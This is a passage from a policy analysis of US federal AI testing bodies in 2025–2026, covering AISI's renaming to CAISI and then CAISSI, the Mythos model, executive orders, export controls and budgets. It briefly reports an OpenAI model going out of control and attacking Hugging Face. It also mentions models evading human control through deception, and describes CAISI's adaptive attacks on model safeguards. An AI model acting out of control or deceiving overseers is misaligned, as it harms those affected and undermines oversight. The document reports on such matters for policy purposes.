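The published figures for the dismissals that followed cover all of NIST, which had roughly 3,400 employees according to Fortune (2025), rather than AISI alone. On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about 15 percent of its workforce, and that this left AISI "gutted". The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the semiconductor program's staff. Unnamed sources had described the plan, although Lawfare later presented it as an announcement by Trump. AISI was vulnerable to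 the cuts because most of its staff were new and still on probation, as Axios (2025) explained the next day.

On March 3, Commerce dismissed only 73 probationary employees at NIST, about one in seven of the number planned, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices. If so, at most 31 came from AISI, and probably far fewer, since NIST has many other programs. Axios also reported that the cut included no technical staff, but this may refer only to the CHIPS employees. Neither report gives a figure for AISI or counts people who resigned. The word "gutted" was premature, but nobody has published a reliable count of the experts AISI lost that spring.

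The hiring drive suffered much more. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit about 250 people for it, told Bennett in April 2025 that perhaps a tenth of them were still in government. She had resigned after 23 days under Trump, so she was estimating from outside government, but other former officials agreed that most of the recruits had left. Brookings pointed out that many were still on probation when the government-wide dismissals began. Others lost their jobs when DOGE took over the US Digital Service and GSA closed 18F. On April 3, soon after the dismissals, OMB told agencies to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems.

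### From AISI to CAISI

Some members of Congress had already wanted to rename AISI. In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, planned to reintroduce a bill that would call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and preserved most of the institute's responsibilities.

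The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd description of AISI, which had no power to regulate.

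CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the core work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, help write voluntary standards, and coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It also became industry's main government contact for testing.

Other duties were new or had a different purpose. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, check them for any hidden backdoors, and follow international competition. Latonero's job at AISI had been to work toward common approaches with other countries' institutes, whereas CAISI was to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lutnick's list included nothing like Reich's work with civil society groups.

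In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers, and that it check Chinese models for censorship and government talking points. The plan also named CAISI among the offices that should recruit leading AI researchers, five months after NIST had prepared to dismiss its probationary staff. The plan could not appropriate money for these priorities.

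### What ended, what continued, and why

| Part of the build-up | Outcome | What it had rested on |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council | Ended with the order | Biden's order |
| Instruction to require reports from developers | Ended with the order | Biden's order, using the 1950 law |
| Hiring drive | Ended, and most recruits left | Biden's order, with many recruits on probation or fixed terms |
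| Chief AI officers and their council | Continued with a new purpose | Biden's order and OMB guidance |
| AISI and at least part of its technical team | Continued as CAISI | The commerce secretary's discretion |
| Testing with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued, at first informally | Voluntary agreements |
| TRAINS | Continued and grew | Staff and equipment from member agencies |

The parts that continued were mostly ones the new administration could use. Legal protection does not explain which parts continued, because Trump's appointees could have ended anything in the lower half of the table without going to Congress.

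The chief AI officers are the clearest example. Trump wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and each agency already had an official whose job was partly to promote it. The officers had also taken over some duties from an order Trump signed in December 2020. OMB's new guidance kept the officers and the inventories of agency AI use that Congress had required. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) concludes that the council kept its form while its purpose moved from managing risk toward deploying AI.

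Denford and colleagues also find a change in the members, with 89 percent of those in the Trump era having come from government jobs, compared with 19 percent under Biden. But they classified Biden's members by their previous job and Trump's by their current one, which would exaggerate the difference. They also identified only 17 members under Biden and nine under Trump, although Biden's order had given seats to at least the 24 largest agencies. Their reading of the OMB guidance is better evidence of the change than these percentages.

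Both administrations cared about the subject TRAINS worked on, and its members brought their own staff. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies. Closing it, like closing the research coordination offices, would have saved little money.

The company tests continued partly because they had never depended on the revoked order. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that early in Trump's term the center was working informally with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether models could hack or help with biological or nuclear weapons. (Johnson dates the start of this work to Trump's term, but the agreements were from 2024.) Some of the testers must have stayed or been replaced quickly. The companies still had reason to want the government's knowledge of weapons, and may also have wanted good relations with the new administration.

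Chance probably played a part too. AISI "narrowly" avoided major cuts, according to Axios. If Commerce had dismissed every probationary employee at NIST in February, as sources expected, AISI would have had few staff left when it was renamed in June.

### Was the safety body weakened or the testing saved?

Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. But MacKenzie argued in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the core mission continued under the new name because lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public supported it.

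The job descriptions from 2024 support the second reading. Christiano's tests were already meant to focus on capabilities of national security concern, and TRAINS dealt with national security from the start. An engineer who tested models for hacking skills in December 2024 could have done much the same work in July 2025. Dropping the contested name may have protected that work, since it gave Lutnick a reason to present the office as his own.

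But the scope of testing did narrow on paper. Biden's order had covered models that might evade human control through deception, as well as those that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The list was not exclusive, so CAISI could still study loss of control. The word "demonstrable" is more of a problem, because a testing office exists partly to find out whether suspected dangers are real, and it may need to test for them before anyone can demonstrate them.

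The government's access to the companies also became less secure. A former senior Commerce official told Axios in February that avoiding the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous later. Under Biden's order, a developer that declined AISI's tests still had to report the results of its own tests. That order ended in January 2025, and a developer could then leave its voluntary agreement with CAISI without breaking any rule.

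On the evidence from 2025, the testing function survived, and the renaming may have helped it. Losing the reporting requirement weakened oversight more than the renaming did but drew much less attention.

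## The federal AI response of 2026

The voluntary agreements faced a harder test in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could quickly find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic decided against releasing it publicly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 companies and organizations so that they could repair their own systems first. A private company had discovered a capability with serious consequences for national security and was deciding who could use it.

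### Which agencies had Mythos in April

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the first to react. Shortly before the release, he and Vice President Vance questioned the heads of large AI and technology companies about their models' security. On the day of the announcement, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks, according to Horizon. Treasury had done little on AI policy until then, but it has long been responsible for protecting the financial system, and banks run on the kind of software that Mythos could attack.

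The NSA was soon using Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had declared the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos too.

Two sources told Axios that CISA, which defends most civilian agencies and advises power plants and banks, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* had said that CISA was already testing it. The Axios account is more specific and probably right. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but an agency cannot use a briefing to check the company's findings or look for flaws in a water utility's software.

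On April 17 Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). Meanwhile, OMB was preparing safeguards so that agencies could use a controlled version of Mythos. Treasury and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were both negotiating access for more civilian agencies.

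Later that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies, citing security and limited computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The administration had not yet issued a rule on who could have such a model, so its influence depended on Anthropic's wish to stay on good terms with it.

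### CAISI gets a director and three new agreements

In the same weeks, Commerce picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the new head of CAISI, and then replaced Burns with Chris Fall. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still being onboarded, and quotes a Commerce spokesman who praised Fall's "scientific leadership".

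Officials had a respectable reason to hesitate over Burns, whose first large task would have been to judge a former employer's most disputed model. But they would have known this before they made the offer. Withdrawing it so late deprived CAISI of a director who understood the models well, and probably also showed other researchers at AI companies that they could lose a government job over a quarrel that did not involve them.

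Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Paul Christiano, whom AISI had recruited in 2024 to design its tests, was still there in July 2026 as head of AI safety. This arrangement resembled one that has worked elsewhere, in which an appointee leads specialists who stay.

On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS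 task force.

Later in May, Commerce removed the section of its website about the three agreements and did not explain why, according to Transformer.

### An order withdrawn hours before the ceremony

The White House spent much of the spring drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Horizon reports that Cairncross's office, ONCD, did much of the drafting, and that Wiles pushed for a voluntary approach. According to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, and the two disagreed about whose job it was. The statute that created ONCD did not settle the dispute, because it gives the director no power over a cabinet secretary.

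Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but withdrew it a few hours before the ceremony. He reportedly did so at the request of David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who said he was speaking for the industry. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance. One industry representative called the process "a mess", and Frazier describes it as an example of "Governance by Phone Call".

Sacks argued that companies were already working with the government before releasing their models, as Anthropic had with Mythos and others had through CAISI. He also argued that an order might slow American companies when they were only narrowly ahead of China.

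Sacks no longer ran AI policy but co-chaired the president's science and technology council, PCAST, whose members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia. Eisenhower's science advisers also had interests of their own, but they earned their influence by checking technical claims. On May 21 an outside adviser stopped an order because of what it might cost companies, and nobody has reported that a technical dispute played a part.

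Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days later. The text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The most important change was to how long companies would give the government to examine a model before public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that this period fell from up to 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order.

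The cut may be smaller than it sounds. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government's 30 days with the model come before a company gives it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners then have the model for a month before the public does, the government has it for about 60 days before public release.

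### What the June directives assigned, and to whom

Under Executive Order 14409, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Companies may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. Treasury also runs a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators work together to find and confirm software flaws and decide which to repair first.

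| Body | Access to Mythos in April | Job under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using it | Its director decides which models are covered |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing it | None of its own, though other agencies consult NIST's director |
| CISA | None, according to Axios | Issues cyber defense directives and helps to develop the test |
| Treasury | Negotiating for it | Leads the clearinghouse and helps to develop the test |
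| ONCD | Negotiating for civilian agencies | Advises on most of the tasks |

CISA received some of the most urgent work, due within 30 days. Its tasks included helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. In April, CISA had been unable to get Mythos for itself, and it was already short of staff.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with the main American developers, but the order mentions only its parent agency, whose role is limited to being consulted. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in the industry argued for giving CAISI a larger role, and that the NSA's AI Security Center already worked with it on evaluations. CAISI's expertise may therefore have reached the new process informally.

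Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) for the defense and intelligence agencies. It went to fifteen officials, none of them from Commerce, and rescinded Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which had made AISI the government's center for testing advanced models. CAISI thus lost the nearest thing it had to a charter, although its agreements and the commerce secretary's instructions stayed in force.

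Most of NSPM-11 is about adopting AI faster. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. They also had to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company could switch off or alter a system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The dispute over Pentagon use of Anthropic's models is the obvious background, though the memorandum does not name the company. If a company repeatedly acts against these policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year.

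Some provisions would build technical competence. Within 120 days, the NSA and the intelligence director were to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. The NSA's AI Security Center was to offer companies joint attack exercises, help vetting staff, and threat intelligence. OPM was to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to call on. The reserve resembles PSAC's panels, and its members would lose touch with government work if agencies seldom called on them.

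### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The June 2 order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing them. This limits what officials can do under that section, but not under other laws. Within weeks, the Commerce Department had used export control law to restrict access to Anthropic's most capable models.

Accounts of the restriction differ. Horizon describes a limit on foreign access to one model. Transformer names two models, Mythos and Fable, and says Commerce blocked them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. These may all describe the same decision. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A company that does not know every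 user's nationality may therefore have to cut off many more people than the rule targets.

Commerce formally made the decision, but by Transformer's account it came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had received a briefing on its abilities. Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in on the response to Mythos included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the head of Commerce's export control bureau, but nobody from CAISI or the NSA. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

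Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council argued for terms easier on industry. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, although the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement that same summer.

CAISI, which could test models, and the export control bureau, which could restrict them, are parts of the same department, yet the test results seem to have had little effect on the decision to block the models. That decision may still have been right. Officials may have had intelligence about foreign attackers that CAISI's tests could not provide, and a model with strong hacking abilities was a reasonable candidate for controls. But nobody outside government could tell what finding had justified blocking the models, or what had changed when officials let them return.

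### The halt to publishing, and how far it ended

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that the White House was reining in CAISI because of growing national security concerns. The administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but argued that published research helps companies and outside researchers understand frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). As an example, he cited CAISI's work warning American businesses about flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

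Assessments resumed on July 17, about five weeks after the newspaper's report. The first, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covered a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write software for cyberattacks. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it well behind the best models at hacking. An assessment of GLM-5.3 followed.

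In early December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications still included no assessment of an American model since the June halt. But the published assessments had mostly been of Chinese models since the unit was renamed in 2025, so the halt was a smaller change than it seemed. The public mainly lost five weeks of reports on Chinese models, and it still has no account of what CAISI has found in the American models that most of the 2026 response was about.

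Companies' own reports offer a partial substitute. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Readers cannot tell whether CAISI found less or found things that neither it nor the companies were free to publish.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, which is hard to reconcile with the April statement that Fall would help America "lead the world" in evaluating models. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head. Raman is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had been sworn in at NIST only on June 30. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation, Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In early September, ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026)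 still mentioned only Raman's acting appointment.

An acting head with another full-time job can keep CAISI's tests running, but would find it much harder to argue with Treasury and the NSA over who should evaluate models, which was the main question about CAISI's future that summer.

### "Artificial" becomes "super"

On September 29, after a summit with technology executives at the White House, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents and communications. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the executives signed a separate accord the same day. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it would not violate a federal rule, but it shows that the heads of the largest AI companies were willing to make their commitments directly to the president instead of through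 CAISI.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Defining the new term is harder than adopting it, because AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for something hypothetical that would surpass human abilities. Federal laws define "artificial intelligence" to cover a much wider range of systems, and NSPM-11 had relied on one of those definitions in June. An executive order cannot rewrite those laws, so agencies still need the old term when they apply them.

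The 60 days ended on November 28. A week later, some agencies were still saying "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Trump said on December 4 that the new term was more accurate, but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. Its duties changed little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as Lutnick's statement of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The unit has kept publishing guidance under the new name. One draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without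 it. Such methods may be as useful as any single test result because other agencies and companies can apply them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the renaming order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force is meant to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, called Clayton the "AI czar", an informal title that Sacks had held before.

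Press accounts differ on the details, and the announcement gives more detail on whom the Force should consult than on what it can do. Announcing a task force gives its leader no new legal power over other departments. Clayton has powers as intelligence director, and NSPM-11 had already given that office the lead on analyzing foreign AI and a role in writing the government's strategy for AI risks. These powers do not extend to Treasury's clearinghouse or Commerce's export controls. Unless a written order expands Clayton's powers, the Force has to persuade those departments or ask Trump to overrule them.

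Putting the intelligence director in charge has some advantages, since Clayton can see classified test results and the intelligence agencies have technical staff to lend. But the Senate had held Clayton's confirmation hearing only in mid-July, so Clayton was still learning a demanding job when the Force was added to it. John Koskinen worked only on the Year 2000 problem and already knew most of the government's senior managers. The director is also an odd fit for the outreach, because pastors and consumer advocates may be slow to speak freely to the head of the spy agencies.

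The Force also added another contender for leadership of the federal AI response, which already had several. In June it was unclear whether Bessent or Cairncross led the response to AI cyber risks, and Trump's announcement did not obviously settle this. Clayton resolving a disagreement between two departments would be a useful early sign of the Force's influence, and much stronger evidence than a report on public opinion about AI.

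### The response beside earlier surges

| Question | Answer in 2026 | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company announced a model with strong hacking abilities | Sputnik |
| Speed | Agencies were using or testing the model within weeks, with staff already in place | The science advisers of 1957 |
| Legal basis | Orders and a memorandum that a president can revoke, plus older export law | Bush's cybersecurity board of 2001 |
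| Staff | People already at the agencies, with plans for new recruits and an outside reserve | PSAC's panels |
| Power over agencies | The president's backing, which shifted from one official to another | The White House cybersecurity coordinator |
| Next president | Unknown until January 2029 | None yet |

The fast start owed more to work done in 2023 and 2024 than to the June order. CAISI could test Mythos in April because AISI had hired testers and signed an agreement with Anthropic under Biden, and enough of both survived the 2025 cuts. If the government had let the unit close in February 2025, it would have had to rely on the NSA alone or on Anthropic's description of its own model.

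Funding is the weakest part of the response. The June order added no money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget. Staff for the clearinghouse therefore have to come from other work. OPM was to expand cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, but only for the program's usual two-year tours.

Nobody can yet say what a new president will do with any of this. But the sixth question also covers competence, and the events of 2026 partly answer that even without a change of president. CAISI lost two directors and its charter, and for five weeks it was not allowed to publish assessments. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that its testing continued through July. So far, the specialists have outlasted their leaders, but their influence has depended on people outside the unit.

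### Was speed worth the secrecy?

The administration argues for speed on the grounds that the United States gains little from safe models if China has better ones. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 was six months behind the best American models overall and four months behind at hacking. If those figures are right, a 90-day wait before each release would use up about half of the overall lead and three-quarters of the lead in hacking. A 30-day wait would use up about a sixth and a quarter, respectively.

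This calculation overstates the burden of a review because it assumes that nothing else happens during that time. A company usually spends some weeks on its own tests before a release, and the government can test at the same time. The comparison is also with models that were publicly available, and Mythos was already ahead of them. Still, the figures make the industry's objection to 90 days look reasonable, and 30 days with early access to an unrestricted model may be enough for a skilled team. The Congressional Research Service points to a more basic gap, which is that a developer can decline to take part.

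The case for secrecy is strongest for hacking. A detailed public report on what a model can break into would help attackers choose their tools and targets. Classified tests can also use the NSA's knowledge of real weaknesses, which a civilian tester might never see. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes want to keep secret a flaw that a hospital would want to repair. Putting the clearinghouse under Treasury reduces this conflict somewhat. It would help more if CAISSI could publish a short summary after each American release, stating which dangers it had tested for and whether the company had fixed what it found, without revealing anything that would help attackers.

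Cooperation with industry gave the government access to the laboratories, and the administration is right that companies share more when they expect help in return. In June CAISI tested an Anthropic model, and days later a restriction took the model offline. There is no sign that the test caused the restriction, but a company that saw this may wonder whether to hand over its next model with the safeguards removed. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. Some companies may cooperate more closely in the hope of avoiding a surprise restriction, while others may wait for a request, which the June order allows them to decline.

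## What oversight of frontier AI requires and what the government has

Under the June order, a company can choose to give the government an unreleased model for 30 days. That time is useful only if people are ready to attack the model, ask it for help with weapons, and work out what its answers mean.

### Six tasks and what each one takes

Testing before release, or pre-deployment evaluation, gets most of the attention, but it is only part of the work.

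| Task | People | Computing | Clearances | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain models before release | A few lawyers and negotiators whom the companies trust | Little, unless the government hosts the model | Only for classified tests | Voluntary agreements |
| Test dangerous abilities | AI engineers, plus specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry | Heavy | Needed for weapons data | Use of the model without its safeguards |
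| Judge company safeguards | Engineers who are good at breaking things | Moderate | Seldom needed | Permission to attack the model, and details of how the safeguards work |
| Follow foreign models | Engineers and country analysts | Moderate | Needed for intelligence reports | None for models anyone can download |
| Investigate incidents | Engineers available at short notice | Varies | Sometimes needed | Company records and interviews |
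| Advise those who decide | Senior staff who understand the tests | Little | High | A place in the meetings |

CAISI's agreements with companies gave it much of the legal access it needed for the first three tasks. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), the agreements gave CAISI access to models before and after release and waived the companies' terms of service so that testers could try to break the models' safeguards.

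Testing a model's abilities takes more labor than running a list of questions. What a model can do depends on the software and tools around it, so testers have to try several arrangements to find the best one. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, according to a 2026 estimate of CAISI's needs by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The score alone would not show that a model found an answer by trying every possibility, or that it failed because the question was faulty.

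Good tests also use a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarizes a warning from UK AISI that policymakers may underestimate models if they rely on low-budget tests. A model that fails to break into a network after an hour of attempts might succeed after a day.

Judging safeguards is a different skill because the tester looks for ways around them. To measure how much effort it takes to break a model, CAISI built a system that tries many attacks, alters the most successful ones and tries again. NIST reported that standard security tests often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

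Testers need clearances to judge whether a model has revealed a nuclear weapons secret, because they have to know the secret. Some tests also require the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a government copy would attract foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* therefore proposes an isolated site with 128 to 512 advanced chips. This is a small cluster by industry standards; Meta used 16,000 chips to train one of its models.

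It would be large by the standards of classified computing. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that the military's Central Command acquired 28 such chips in 2025, and that the command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much capacity on classified networks.

The government is least prepared to investigate incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists the activities of the unit's six teams, and incident investigation is not among them. An investigator would need to see the company's logs and question its engineers, but CAISSI has only voluntary agreements with companies.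 The Federation's memo suggests that officials study whether the government needs subpoena powers like those of the board that investigates plane crashes.

### CAISSI's staff and money

The America First Policy Institute put CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30 in 2026. Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 through 2026. The Institute for Progress counts $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which was spread over two years.

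The second of those years ended on September 30. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the budget as $10 million again. Unless other money has replaced the loan, CAISSI lost about a third of its funding around the time it was renamed.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200, the cap on the ordinary federal pay scale in 2025. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and no computing. AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the federal cap and senior researchers at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

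NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* shows that in December 2025 CAISI was looking for engineers, biologists and hacking experts. By the end of September 2026, all six teams had stopped hiring. NIST gave no reason. A shortage of money seems more likely than full teams, because ABC News reported departures.

CAISSI may also lose some of its managers to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials there to work under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. The move could bring test results closer to the people who make decisions, and the distance between them was the weak point when Commerce blocked Anthropic's models. But three people are at least a tenth of the staff, and the tests still need supervisors. Critics quoted by ABC News also feared that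 the White House might soften findings that the industry disliked, while others expected the unit to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

### What more money would buy

| Source of the figure | Amount per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million | Roughly the present work, with small improvements |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" version | $26 million | Core tests of new American and foreign models, and basic standards |
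| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones |
| America First Policy Institute | $50 million to $100 million | More staff and computing, help for other agencies, and regular reports on foreign competition |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" version | $84 million | All the tasks that the AI Action Plan gave CAISI |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff, a secure computing site, and emergency warnings to the president |
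| Draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | $100 million | A larger CAISI that would also license outside auditors |

With $84 million instead of $26 million, CAISI could mostly do a wider range of work and do it more often. With the smaller sum, it could check new models for the most serious dangers but would have little time to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad. Under the larger plan, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running tests and following the field, $10.2 million to sharing results and working with industry and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would cover support staff, contracts, computing and overhead.

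The $84 million looks low because of two assumptions. The Institute for Progress sets computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million, and UK AISI's warning about cheap tests suggests that this may not be enough. The plan also assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. A test stops being informative once every new model passes it, and at the current rate of progress that could happen much sooner.

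The Federation's plan costs more because it includes the secure site and a director with a direct line to the president and the National Security Council. The enlarged unit would take more than 18 months to reach full capacity. If the money arrived in early 2027, the unit would be ready in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, a few months before a new president takes office.

Representative Jay Obernolte told Kratsios at a July hearing that the true need was "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources but didn't endorse a figure. Obernolte had already withdrawn an amendment for that amount, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop. Sources gave Transformer another reason, a House rule that bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was then $20 million. The bill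 would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

The Commerce Department could raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can direct roughly 70 percent of it. The increase would take about 9 percent of that flexible money away from NIST's other laboratories, which may explain why nobody has done it.

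### How many models a small office can test

A hypothetical office has 20 evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year. They spend half their time testing models and the other half building new tests, writing guidance and answering questions from agencies. This leaves 460 person-weeks a year for testing (20 × 46 × ½). If a thorough test of one model takes 18 person-weeks, the office can complete about 25 tests a year.

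CAISI's actual output was probably close to this. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 5, 2026, or about 26 a year if the count starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Some of these may have been much smaller than the tests in the example.

The hypothetical office could test twenty-five models a year, but that would not have been enough in the autumn of 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Testing those four models would take 72 person-weeks, and the office has 70 available in seven weeks. It would have had nobody left to test the new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that November, or any Chinese ones.

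Not every release needs full testing. If half the models were minor updates that took 6 person-weeks each, the average would fall to 12 person-weeks and the office could test 38 models a year. Automation could reduce the work further, since AI systems can already generate attacks and test materials. But someone has to decide which updates are minor before testing them, and a small update can occasionally bring a large new ability.

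The yearly total also doesn't account for timing. To finish 18 person-weeks of work within the 30-day window, an office needs four or five people working on nothing else. With the equivalent of ten full-time testers, it can handle two models at once. A third company that submits a model in the same month would have to wait or accept a less thorough test, and because the arrangement is voluntary, it may release the model instead.

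### Britain's institute

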